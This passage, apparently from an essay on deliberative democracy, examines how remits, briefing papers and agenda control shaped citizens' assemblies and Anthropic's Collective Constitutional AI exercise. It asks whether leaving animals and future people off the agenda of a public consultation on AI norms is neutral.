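Briefing papers can influence opinion through framing, which means emphasising some considerations over others without necessarily changing the facts. Discussion might correct this, because people can raise what the paper left out. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested experimentally how conversations changed the effects of frames that participants had already received from elites, such as politicians. Conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the framing effects, but those in which everyone shared the same perspective did not change them.

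So the benefit comes from disagreement within the group, and time to talk isn't enough. This is a problem for an assembly whose members all read the same briefing. If the briefing describes the question about animals only as a matter of respecting users' requests, a small group may contain nobody who thinks of it differently. An organiser can reduce the risk by including rival descriptions of the issue and mixing members who start from different ones, though someone still has to choose which descriptions to include.

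### Which powers discussion leaves with the setter

Discussion most clearly reduces the influence that comes from choosing the order of votes. If it brings nearly everyone's preferences onto one line, there will usually be a Condorcet winner, and members who vote sincerely will adopt it whatever the order of amendment votes. The deliberative polls suggest that discussion is most likely to align preferences in this way on unfamiliar issues that have a natural scale. Norms for how AI systems treat animals may be unfamiliar to most members, but the example of the user's request shows that these norms have more than one natural scale.

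The protection is weaker when members can trade one issue against another. Hana, Ivan and Jo had single-peaked preferences on caution and on animals separately, but still had a cycle once a proposal could change both. Discussion could only remove the cycle by bringing them to see the two issues as one, or by changing what they wanted.

Discussion does little about options that are missing from the list. As the road budget example showed, a chair can change the result by leaving out the median option even when preferences are single-peaked. Members who talk may notice that an option is missing, but this helps only if the rules let them add it. Participants in the New Haven poll could rank only the four arrangements in the questionnaire. Formal work on the benefits of discussion often takes the options as given too. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), small random groups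 compare pairs of options from a fixed list, and a voting rule combines their conclusions. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025), which also uses a fixed list, reports a proof that discussion in groups of three can improve the final choice for the population as a whole.

Finally, discussion gives organisers some powers they would lack in a simple vote. A first draft, a briefing paper or a persuasive moderator can change the result, but only if members are willing to reconsider their views. Discussion can remove a cycle only under the same condition, so choosing members who never change their minds would eliminate this influence but also the main benefit of deliberation.

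## How have remits and starting questions shaped citizens' assemblies and public input on AI?

In a citizens' assembly, around 100 randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss a public issue and make recommendations. The body that commissions the assembly sets its remit, the question or task that members must address, before anyone writes a briefing paper, chooses speakers or trains a moderator. The remit can therefore limit what the papers, speakers and moderators cover.

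### What Parliament decided for Climate Assembly UK

Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it and asked its 108 members how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The government had already put that target into law, so members were to discuss how to meet it, not whether it was the right target.

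The committees also decided much of what the assembly would discuss under the question. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021), which draws on surveys, interviews and observation of the assembly, reports that Parliament gave the organisers, the public participation charity Involve, a list of topics, questions and priorities. The committees wanted enough time for travel, for homes, and for shopping, food and land use. They also named topics that Involve should give less priority if time ran short, including freight transport, direct industrial emissions and emissions from making imported goods.

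Some members asked why the assembly was not covering freight. When members raised omissions like this, the lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had decided in advance which topics to leave out.

To fit everything in, the organisers divided members at random into three topic groups and did not let them switch. On some questions only the relevant group voted, because the other members had not heard the evidence. In a group of 36, 19 votes make a majority, so fewer than a fifth of the assembly's members could pass a recommendation. Civil servants told Elstub and colleagues that this made the results harder to present to ministers.

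The random division guarded against the kind of control that the designer had in Plott and Merlob's experiment, since nobody could place particular members in particular groups. But it did not help the groups coordinate, and members settled recommendations on travel without knowing what another group was deciding about shopping. The flying club's members had faced the same difficulty.

Members also felt less influential as the assembly went on. On a scale where 1 meant the most influence over decisions and 5 the least, the average answer went from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third. Elstub and colleagues link this to the division into groups, but the type of decision had also changed. Members chose general principles in the first weekend, and by the third they were voting on options that experts had written.

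### Voting on the experts' options

The group on travel had to rank three possible futures, which the organisers called Fast Action, Change Cars and Driving, and Reducing Travel. Each combined several policies, such as a date for banning new petrol cars and a target for reducing driving. First-choice votes split evenly between Fast Action and Change Cars and Driving, so the final report combined the two and recommended a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2 to 5 percent per decade.

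Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025), in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, point out that members had to judge each scenario as a whole, so the votes do not show which parts they liked. The travel recommendation merged two of the experts' three scenarios, so it included most of what the experts had offered.

Members could support as many individual policies as they wished, and they approved most of them. Demski and colleagues accept that these answers were real opinions, but warn that people tend to agree with whatever they are asked about in a survey. They also found that the assembly's report sometimes gave members' reasons in the same words as the experts' slides. One slide listed as a benefit that air quality would "improve quickly", and the same phrase appears in the report as a view members expressed.

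Some members objected to the scenarios because they had not helped write them. One refused to take part in the first vote of the third weekend and told the researchers, "I didn't own what was being asked of me."

### What British members managed to add

Members could post missing issues on a board, and their suggestions led to a session on how the recovery from COVID-19 might affect the path to net zero. On the last day they could also propose their own recommendations. The assembly supported 39 of these, including a call for legislation to protect future generations, a topic Parliament had not set.

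An open session can therefore lead members to consider people whom the remit does not mention, but an issue raised on the last day gets less consideration than one that speakers have covered over two weekends. The members who proposed these recommendations received no further evidence or help in developing them, and Demski and colleagues found that the statement on future generations remained an abstract principle.

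Two other proposals would have brought the net zero date forward from 2050, and neither won a majority. These votes are weak evidence that informed citizens oppose faster action, because the organisers had built the whole assembly around 2050 and provided no evidence for an earlier date.

### How the French convention differed

France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate began in October 2019. President Emmanuel Macron commissioned it largely in response to the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that started over a planned rise in the carbon tax. A civil society group, the Gilets Citoyens, negotiated the convention's question with the government. The question was how France could cut emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice".

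| | Climate Assembly UK | French convention |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Six parliamentary committees | The president |
| Target | Net zero by 2050 | At least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 |
| Who drafted most proposals | Expert advisers | Members, with expert and legal help |
| Members' part in planning | Could suggest extra topics | Could suggest topics and speakers; two sat on the governing committee at each session |
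| Final votes | Some by topic groups of about 36 | By all members, on blocks of measures |
| Members | 108, chosen partly by attitude to climate change | 150, chosen without regard to that attitude |
| Budget | £560,000 | €5.4 million |
| Result | 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

French members developed their proposals over several sessions, so they could revisit ideas that had failed. The group on consumption, for example, dropped a measure on reusing glass and later brought part of it back as a deposit scheme. The convention's recommendations also departed further from existing policy than the British ones. They included a law against ecocide (severe destruction of the environment) and extensive limits on advertising.

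Giving members more control did not make the agenda neutral. The organisers dropped a scheduled discussion of the carbon tax after some members objected, and it is unclear whether the other members agreed. Demski and colleagues say the convention's light facilitation may have let the more vocal members dominate. At the end, members could vote only on blocks of measures, so someone who disliked one measure had to weigh it against the rest of its block.

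The structure also limited what members could explore. Several people in the consumption group wanted to discuss the economic system, including whether the economy should keep growing. In their notes, they described changing that system as a major problem but also as "utopian". The programme gave them no organised way to pursue the subject, which did not appear in the recommendations.

### Why two assemblies cannot isolate the effect of a remit

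The French convention's bolder recommendations may not be due to its question, which mentioned social justice and a nearer date. The convention also had about ten times the British assembly's budget, more time and a different way of writing proposals, and its members were more favourable to climate policy than the French public. Any of these differences could have led to bolder recommendations under the British question too.

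The political situation also influenced both the remit and the members. The Yellow Vests had made fairness a national issue before the convention met, so French members might have raised it whatever the question said. British members did so without any prompt in theirs, and fairness became one of the assembly's main principles. (Demski and colleagues suggest that expert speakers, or widely shared values, may explain this.)

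The detailed comparison acknowledges a further weakness. It traces how recommendations emerged on travel in Britain and on consumption in France, so both the subject and the assembly differed. It can show step by step that an expert's scenario became a recommendation, but not what the same people would have recommended if Parliament had asked something else.

Organisers could test the effect of a remit by recruiting one sample, dividing it at random, and giving each half a different remit with the same budget, speakers and facilitators. The New Haven deliberative poll used a similar split on a small scale. A full assembly is expensive, but a single weekend with two versions of the question would provide better evidence than a comparison between countries.

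### A broad field first, then a specific question

Elstub and colleagues propose dividing the choice of remit into two steps. The commissioning body names a broad field on which it wants advice. Assembly members then spend a weekend learning about the field and choose the specific questions they will answer. The commissioning body gets recommendations it can use and learns what informed citizens consider most important.

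As evidence that members could do this, Elstub and colleagues cite surveys in which most members said they had learned a lot in the first weekend. That is encouraging, but someone can learn a lot and still not know which topics have been left out. A better precedent is a climate assembly in the North of Tyne region of England, where the organisers set a broad remit and participants chose which ways of cutting emissions to focus on.

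The proposal's acknowledged risks are that members might choose questions that don't interest the commissioner, fail to narrow the field enough, or spend much of their time deciding. Irish assemblies have saved time by letting a small group of members advise on the programme, though this gives those members more influence than the rest.

The company's first step, setting the field, still matters a great deal. If it sets the field as "how our assistant should treat its users", members can choose privacy, honesty or many other topics, but not animals. If it asks instead how the assistant should treat everyone its answers affect, members can choose animals or future people, provided the first weekend's speakers mention them. Members also need a rule for choosing among the possible questions, and Barberà and Gerber's results show that members can act strategically in that choice too. The fairness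 of the two-step remit is a separate question from its neutrality.

### How much control have Irish officials kept?

Ireland has used assemblies more often than most countries, so members' control over the agenda can be compared across them. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021) draws on in-person observation of one assembly and interviews with people involved in several. The Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had ten topics, of which the government set eight and the convention chose two after consulting the public. Members also went beyond one of the government's questions. Asked to consider lowering the voting age to 17, they voted for 16.

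The assembly that followed in 2016 could not choose any of its five topics, but its members moved climate change from last to third on the agenda. They also persuaded Parliament to grant three extra weekends, one each for abortion, the ageing population and climate change.

Control of the topics did not mean that the government was seeking a particular answer, and on abortion, politicians used that control to give away the decision. According to *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026), abortion reached the agenda because an independent member of parliament made it a condition of supporting a minority government. Courant argues that most politicians avoided taking a public position on it for fear of losing votes, and left the assembly with a task they did not want. The assembly's members voted to legalise abortion, and the country did so after a referendum in 2018.

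Officials keep considerable power after the topic is set. The prime minister appoints the chair and the secretary. *Reflections from the Chair*, an account by the chair of the 2022–23 assembly on biodiversity loss, describes the chair as the sole judge of proceedings. The chair oversees the programme and works with civil servants to draft recommendations, which members then revise and vote on. But that assembly's programme included a session on the rights of nature, the idea that nature can have legal rights, only because members asked for one.

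That request is a useful precedent for an assembly on AI because it brought a non-human interest into a discussion the organisers had planned without it. It depended on the chair being willing to listen and on members having heard of the idea.

Critics quoted by Saintraint worry that chairs influence results through their choice of experts, and that political control of the agenda stops assemblies from challenging those in power. Irish civil servants reply that the public already trusts them to run core institutions, so there is no special reason to distrust them with assemblies. This reply addresses the concern about bias better than the concern about control, because even an impartial official can leave out a topic.

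The government can also decline to hold an assembly. Saintraint notes that the current government has done so, and no other institution in Ireland can start an assembly.

### The question Anthropic put to the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write principles for a language model. Anthropic was already training its model Claude on a list of principles written by its own employees, which it called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the two organisations produced a public version of the constitution and trained a model on it.

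The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They could submit their own statements only after voting on 30, or on all the available statements if there were fewer. In trial runs, people unfamiliar with the subject had sent in confused or irrelevant suggestions, so the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

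Participants in Anthropic's exercise had far more freedom to add to the agenda than members of the British climate assembly. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. But the organisers asked them for rules for a chatbot, so whether the company should offer one was already settled. They also rejected suggestions about matters that a written constitution could not change. For example, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, reports that the organisers removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records.

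### Did the organisers' starting statements matter?

The organisers began with 21 statements of their own, to show participants what a suitable contribution looked like. In trials without examples, participants had often been confused. Seven of the 21 came directly from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The others covered a range of views, including two opposing statements on whether individual liberty should come before the common good.

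Huang and colleagues think the organisers' 21 example statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the examples. But a comparison of the lists shows that nine of the 21 appear almost word for word in the final constitution, some merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's earlier principles, so the company's own ideas could enter the public's constitution through the examples.

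The overlap does not prove that the examples changed anyone's mind. Most of the nine, such as the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, are hard to oppose, and participants might have suggested them anyway. None of the eight examples the researchers had marked as potentially controversial survived in the same form. To measure the examples' influence, the organisers would have had to rerun the process with a different set.

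The starting statements may also have affected which subjects came to mind. They mention users, human rights, marginalised communities and humanity, but not animals or future people. The final constitution's 75 principles don't mention them either, though two come close. One favours the answer that least endorses cruelty, without specifying to whom, and another favours the answer less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity, which would protect future people indirectly. Many others refer only to humans, such as the principle of contributing to "the good of humans".

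The final text does not mention animals, but that is poor evidence that participants did not care about them. To become a principle, a statement had to occur to someone, pass moderation and win enough support.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements under rules it had set beforehand with Anthropic. It removed duplicates and anything hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly worded or technically impossible. It also excluded statements about what the product could do rather than the values it should follow. About a quarter of the submitted statements remained.

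Where they could, moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. They expanded one participant's "Never sexually harass" to say that the AI should never sexually harass users. This turned a fragment into a sentence but also narrowed the rule, since the original covered everyone. A moderator could easily narrow a rule against cruelty in the same way by adding the word "people".

Next, the researchers ranked the statements by how much agreement they had across groups. Software compared participants' votes and placed people who voted alike in the same group, which produced two groups. For each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that would agree:

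score(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B).

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72. The score was meant to prevent a large group from imposing its views on a small one.

The researchers then counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which set the cut-off score at 0.723. They matched the length mainly because they knew that training worked with a constitution of about that size. The existing constitution therefore determined how many of the public's ideas could enter the new one.

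This test favours statements that hardly anyone opposes. If 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of another group of equal size agreed that the chatbot should consider animals, the statement would score 0.67 and fail, although more than four-fifths of participants supported it. In the actual exercise, the two opposing statements on liberty and the common good both failed. The constitution tends to leave out issues on which people disagree, so the model's behaviour on those issues depends on its other principles and the rest of its training.

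Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. Three people did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus. Participants did not vote on the resulting principles, so nobody knows whether they would have approved all of them.

### Software that sets part of the agenda

Participants cast an average of 34 votes each, so most of them saw only a small part of the list. An algorithm in Polis selected which statements to show them. Anthropic says it removed duplicates partly because people may have submitted an idea without seeing that someone else had already proposed it. The selection also affects what people think of adding. For example, someone who sees a statement about farm animals may go on to write one about wildlife that they might not otherwise have thought of.

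The way the software groups participants also affects whether a statement passes, though less obviously. Suppose 86 out of 100 people agree with a statement. If the software divides them into two groups of 50, with 43 supporters in each, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If it divides them into groups of 60 and 40, with 58 and 28 supporters, the score is 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.723, the statement passes in the first case and fails in the second, although the votes are the same.

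The software forms the groups from votes on all the statements together. Adding a few divisive statements on another subject could therefore regroup the participants and change which principles succeed. This is the kind of dependence between questions that Dietrich showed to be open to agenda manipulation. The example exaggerates the danger for a long list, where a few additions would usually change the groups only slightly. (The cut-off would move as well, because it depends on every statement's score.)

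Training used another set of questions, which participants never saw. Under Anthropic's method, a language model receives a prompt and two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. A principle about animals would have little effect if none of the prompts raised a subject that affects animals. Anthropic used the same prompts for the public constitution and its own, and later called this a likely mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

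The researchers trained both models in the same way except for the constitution, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to its text. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between the British and French assemblies. It shows how changing the constitution affects a model's behaviour, but not how the constitution would have changed if the organisers had asked the public a different question.

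The researchers did ask the models one question about animals: whether society should ban dogfights to the death. The model trained on the public constitution answered yes, because dogfighting is cruel and causes "immense suffering". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to give advice. Neither constitution mentions animals, so the first answer must have come from more general principles or from earlier training. One prompt about a practice that most people condemn is weak evidence of how either model would handle, for example, a request for a meat recipe.

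### Summaries and stand-ins

An organiser could also have a language model do the work that Huang and colleagues did by hand. Suppose three participants write separately about pets, farm animals and wildlife. A model might combine their statements into a principle about animals, or put each under a general heading such as kindness and lose the word "animal". If the result depends on which statements come first, their order becomes part of the agenda. Organisers can check for this by shuffling the statements, summarising them several times and comparing the results. They can also let participants vote on the summary, which would catch omissions common to every version.

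An AI agent voting in place of a participant could vote on all 275 statements instead of 34, so no algorithm would need to choose which ones the participant sees. But the agent would have to guess the participant's opinion on subjects the two had never discussed. If thousands of agents used the same model and all guessed that the participants they represented had no interest in animals, a larger sample would not correct the error. Organisers could reduce such errors by having agents abstain on statements about undiscussed subjects and refer them to the participants.

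A company that asks people only to rank answers to prompts it has written gives them even less control over the agenda than Polis did. If a prompt is about a recipe, participants can say which answer they prefer, and perhaps why, but they cannot ask for a prompt about wildlife. The rankings may still measure opinion accurately on the cases included. To learn what else people would have raised, the company has to let them write some of the prompts.

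## Is leaving animals and future people off the agenda a neutral default?

When a company lets participants write their own prompts, they can raise whatever matters to them, but animals and future people reach the agenda only if a human puts them there. Being on it then helps them only as far as the human members care about them. If an organiser tries to avoid bias by leaving both groups out and letting members discuss what concerns them directly, the AI system will still affect animals and future people, but something other than the assembly will determine how.

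### A topic, an option and a seat

Arguments about "including animals" often treat three decisions as one. An organiser can make animals a topic, offer options that favour them, or give them a seat or proxy vote. The first two change the agenda, while the third changes who votes.

Suppose Kira, Leo and Mona want an assistant to mention animal suffering in 60, 10 and 0 percent of relevant conversations, respectively. The assistant currently never mentions it, and each votes sincerely for whichever figure is closer to their own.

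| What the organiser does | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves the topic out | 0% |
| Adds the topic and lets members propose any figure | 10% |
| Adds the topic but offers only 60% or no change | 0% |
| Adds the topic, allows any figure, and seats two trustees for animals who want 100% | 60% |

Leaving the topic out is not neutral about the outcome, because the same three people with the same views would have chosen 10 percent if offered it. But adding the topic doesn't guarantee that result. If the only alternative to silence is 60 percent, Leo and Mona vote for silence, and the organiser can still truthfully say that the assembly considered animals.

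The two trustees raise the figure from 10 to 60 percent, although none of the original members has changed their mind. The theorems on agenda control can't show whether this is a bias, because they compare agendas for a fixed group of voters. They apply again once the five voters are in place, since somebody still has to choose the questions and options. (A trustee who could speak and make proposals but not vote would affect only the agenda and the discussion.)

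In *The open society and its animals*, Vink (2019) discusses several ways to represent animals, including reserved seats in parliament and a commission that might have a veto. Animals can't instruct a representative or complain about a bad one, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that anyone acting for such a group was taking care of it, not representing it. Vink replies, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that small children already have trustees who act for them without instructions. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren similarly argued that future people can be represented as long as the trustee's judgements about their interests are better than random.

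This shows that trustees are possible, but not how many votes they should have. Vink treats that as a separate problem, along with preventing abuse of the position and handling conflicts between animals' interests. The number matters in the example, because with one trustee no majority could overturn any figure between 10 and 60 percent, while with two the outcome is 60 percent.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that having a representative doesn't let unborn people participate, because they can't authorise anyone to act for them. On this view, such a representative is only an arrangement that might make decisions morally better. If so, organisers should judge trustee seats by whether they improve decisions, and can't defend them as giving everybody a say.

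### What decides when the assembly doesn't?

An AI assistant can't avoid the question of how to treat animals and future people, even if an assembly has left them off its agenda. When a user asks for a recipe, the assistant either mentions the animals involved or doesn't. When a user asks for the cheapest way to store hazardous waste, its answer gives some weight or none to the people who will live near the site in a century.

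If the developer's guidelines don't settle such cases, the outcome depends on training. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the make-up of the training data shapes a system's strengths and weaknesses, and that a few decision-makers typically choose how to collect and select that data. Many people treat killing a dog as cruelty and killing a pig as farming, and a model trained on their writing could learn the same distinction without anyone having voted for it.

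Leaving animals off the agenda can also favour them. Suppose the developer's guidelines already lead the assistant to mention animal suffering in 30 percent of relevant conversations, and Kira, Leo and Mona would cut that to 10 percent if they could vote on it. An advocate for animals would then have good reason to keep the topic off the agenda. Omitting it preserves whatever the developer has already done, which members may not know.

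The default matters even when the topic is on the agenda. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes in which only the agenda setter can make a proposal, and voters must accept it or keep the status quo. The median voter can't hold out for a better offer because nobody else can make one.

Suppose the setter wants as many mentions of animal suffering as possible. Leo is the median voter, and his ideal figure is 10 percent. If the default is 0, he will accept anything closer to 10 than 0 is, so the setter can propose 19 percent and win with his vote and Kira's. If the default is 8 percent, the most the setter can get is just under 12. In general, when the default *q* is below the median voter's ideal *m*, the limit is

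2*m* − *q*.

The further the default is from what the median voter wants, the more the setter can demand. A setter who wants few mentions has the same freedom when the default is bad. If the default is 0, this setter can either propose 1 percent, which Leo will accept, or make no proposal and keep the figure at 0.

Before 1987, if voters in an Oregon school district rejected its proposed operating levy, the fallback spending level was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the alternative. The organiser of an AI assembly could similarly announce a moderate default before the vote, although choosing that default is also agenda control.

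### Keeping an issue out as a form of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that political scientists had looked for power mainly by asking who won open disputes. They thought people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that don't threaten them. In an AI assembly, a company could do this by asking only about the assistant's tone if it expected a question about food to lead to demands it didn't want to meet.

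Matthew Crenson looked for this kind of power in American cities in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had dirty air, but East Chicago acted against it in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to Gary's dependence on a single company, U.S. Steel. The company hardly had to campaign against regulation, because people expected it to object.

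Critics of this approach replied that a group leaves countless issues undiscussed, most of them because nobody cares about them. An issue's absence from an agenda is therefore not evidence of power by itself. Crenson's comparison helps because it shows that people in a similar city did raise the issue. For an assembly, comparable evidence would be members asking for a topic when the rules let them. Irish members asked to discuss the rights of nature, and British members raised future generations, which suggests that at least some people want to discuss such interests when they can.

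Most excluded groups can complain, which gives organisers another warning. If a company leaves workers out of a consultation, for example, they can protest. Animals and future people never complain about an agenda, so an organiser who treats the lack of complaints as consent will always conclude that leaving them out is acceptable.

### The case for leaving them out

An omission that affects the result may still be justified. Every agenda leaves out almost everything it could have contained, and a weekend on animals leaves members less time for privacy or fraud. If members learn too little about any topic to reach a considered view, adding another topic makes the assembly worse.

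A shortage of time explains why some topics must be left out, but not why animals and future people should be among them. Chen and Eraslan (2015), in *Dynamic Agenda Setting*, model a governing party that can address only one issue at a time. They show that the party's choice of what to address first can be distorted because it affects which issues come up later. Reputation can matter too. The politician in *What to put on and what to keep off the Table?* (2012) wants to make good decisions but also to look capable, and can keep the status quo by not addressing an issue. A company has similar reasons to avoid a controversial subject, and may blame a lack of time.

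Another reason to leave animals and future people off the agenda is that they may fall outside the commissioner's mandate. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the political theorist David Miller (2020) distinguishes a deciding body's membership from its scope, meaning the issues it may decide. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and this restriction isn't obviously undemocratic. Likewise, a hospital that consults patients about an appointment-booking assistant has little reason to ask them about wildlife. The argument is much weaker for the developer of a general-purpose assistant that gives advice on diets, farming and pest control, because the developer already influences how people treat animals and can change that advice.

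The best reason to leave animals and future people off the agenda may be that members have other priorities. If people know they could discuss animals but would rather discuss privacy, an organiser who insists on animals replaces their priorities with the organiser's own. But this defence only works if members had the choice. It is also less convincing when members benefit from ignoring a group, as they might if a rule protecting future people made the assistant less useful today.

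Most members may prefer a result that includes animals to one that leaves them out, as in the example of Hana, Ivan and Jo. This can be true even if a second issue unsettles a majority, as an organiser might worry it will.

### Can anyone identify the affected before setting the agenda?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle can't settle who belongs in an assembly before anyone argues about the agenda. Whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on the options it has and on who votes. An organiser would therefore need to know the outcome before choosing the people who will produce it.

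Lagerspetz illustrates the problem with a choice between two alternatives, where the first would change only A's situation and the second only B's. If only people whose situation the actual decision changes may vote, then only A may vote if the group picks the first alternative, and only B if it picks the second. Yet both have something at stake before the decision is made.

The agenda causes the same problem at an earlier stage. A developer that asks an assembly only about the assistant's tone can say, perhaps correctly, that the answers won't affect animals. If it had asked about food advice, the answers could have affected a great many animals. The developer can't justify leaving animals out by saying that the decision doesn't affect them, because it chose what the assembly would decide.

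Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda could affect. As Lagerspetz quotes him, this would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin accepted that this was impractical and suggested seeking the best feasible approximation.

Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. On this reading, there should ideally be no boundaries. The principle also provides no measure of which workable arrangement comes closest to that ideal. A national vote includes more of humanity than a local one, but the reasons that rule out a global vote may count against a national one too.

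Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether including unaffected people does any harm. Goodin expected such people to vote at random, so that a million of them would split about evenly and leave the result to the thousand who had something at stake. Lagerspetz objects that people often vote on trivial interests or old prejudices, which don't cancel out. The objection is even stronger for animals and future people, who have the most at stake but can't vote. Even if the other votes did cancel out, no affected voters would be left to decide.

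Others have tried to defend a narrower principle. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the version that includes only those actually affected against Goodin's charge of incoherence. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If this test were applied to a developer, who counts as affected would depend on what the company could decide, regardless of what it has put on this year's agenda. Animals would count if the developer could change its food advice and foresee the consequences, even if the assembly discussed only tone.

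It doesn't follow that animals should vote. David Miller argues that people whose interests a decision affects can usually demand that the deciding body consider those interests, but not that it include them as members. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Owen similarly concludes that the main arguments for the principle support a duty to justify decisions to the people they affect, but don't by themselves establish a right to vote.

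Animals and future people can receive consideration. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, separates the question of which people should vote from the problem of beings who can't take part but could have proxies. Lagerspetz limits the all-affected principle to competent adults. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* suggests why such cases are awkward. Future people are a problem for the view that democracy adds up voters' interests, and the essay examines where that view must give way to the view that voting helps a group find the right answer. On the second view, a group's answer about animals can be wrong even if it perfectly reflects its members' interests, so members need the topic on the agenda and the relevant evidence in front of them.

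### Voting on the rules

If no principle settles who should choose the agenda, an organiser might ask the members to choose it. But this may not help, because people choose rules partly for the results they expect, so a disagreement about results can become a disagreement about rules. Riker (1980) makes this argument in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*. Majority preferences alone rarely produce a stable result, which gave political scientists reason to study the rules that do, but Riker described the rules themselves as "congealed tastes".

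In the three-member assembly that chose between silence (N), a limited rule (L) and always weighing animals' interests (F), each of the three voting orders produces a different result when members vote sincerely. If members know this and vote on which order to use, they rank the orders by their results: the first member ranks them N, L, F; the second L, F, N; and the third F, N, L. The majority cycle among policies then recurs among voting orders, and whoever schedules the votes on the orders can determine the policy.

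This regress concerns the stability of rules, and another concerns their legitimacy. If a decision is democratic only when the group chose its rules democratically, the group must have chosen the rules for choosing those rules democratically too, and so on without end. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reject the requirement. In their example, a monarch introduces fair voting rules just before giving up power, and the people's later decisions are democratic even if the people would have voted against those rules. By the same reasoning, a company's choice of the first agenda doesn't automatically make an assembly undemocratic. But that choice may still affect what the assembly decides, which is Riker's concern.

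One reply to Riker is that rules can last even if nothing above them enforces them. Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game* (2016) describes an approach that treats rules as part of a wider equilibrium, in which people follow them because they would do no better by departing from them, given how everyone else behaves. Ordeshook's *Constitutional stability* draws on Russell Hardin's related idea that constitutions are coordination devices. Drivers keep to one side of the road for a similar reason, even if they would have picked the other.

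These replies explain how a rule can survive disagreement, but Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, note that people also break, reinterpret and revise rules. Riker himself called institutions "unstable constants". An assembly that meets for a few weekends may need its rules to last only that long. Members may also agree on a rule more easily before they know which result it will favour.

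However, a rule's stability does little to protect animals and future people. A rule can last because everyone who could overturn it is content with it, and animals and future people can't overturn any rule. So a rule that ignores them completely could be among the most stable.

### When members vote on what to discuss

Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each stakeholder group should have at each stage of AI development. An assembly could choose its topics in a similar way. Judging from formal models, the result would probably depend heavily on the rule for admitting a topic.

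In Barberà and Gerber's model, the group either adopts one of two positions on each issue or leaves the issue open. Any agenda setter can add an issue, but nobody can remove one. In one example, three club members may nominate three candidates, and a candidate needs two votes. Each member likes two candidates and strongly opposes a third, who is different for each member. Compared with leaving the matter open, a member gains 1.1 and 1.2 points from the two candidates they like and loses 2.96 from the one they oppose.

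If anyone nominates a candidate, the member who opposes that candidate will lose the vote, and can make up some of the loss by nominating the other two. All three candidates then win, and every member ends up 0.66 points worse off than with no nominations. The members foresee this, so nobody nominates anyone, even though a majority supports each candidate. An assembly could leave animals, future people and privacy off its agenda in the same way, even if a majority wanted a rule on each.

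Members may even leave an issue off the agenda when they all agree on it. In another example, three voters want the same position on one issue, whatever happens on the others. But adding that issue would change the group's vote on a second and lead someone to add a third. All three voters would like the combined result less, so they leave the agreed issue off. Barberà and Gerber prove that this can't happen if the group votes on each issue separately, a fixed number of votes is needed, and members' preferences on one issue don't depend on the others. An organiser who wants agreement about animals to show could therefore keep that vote separate from votes on packages of issues.

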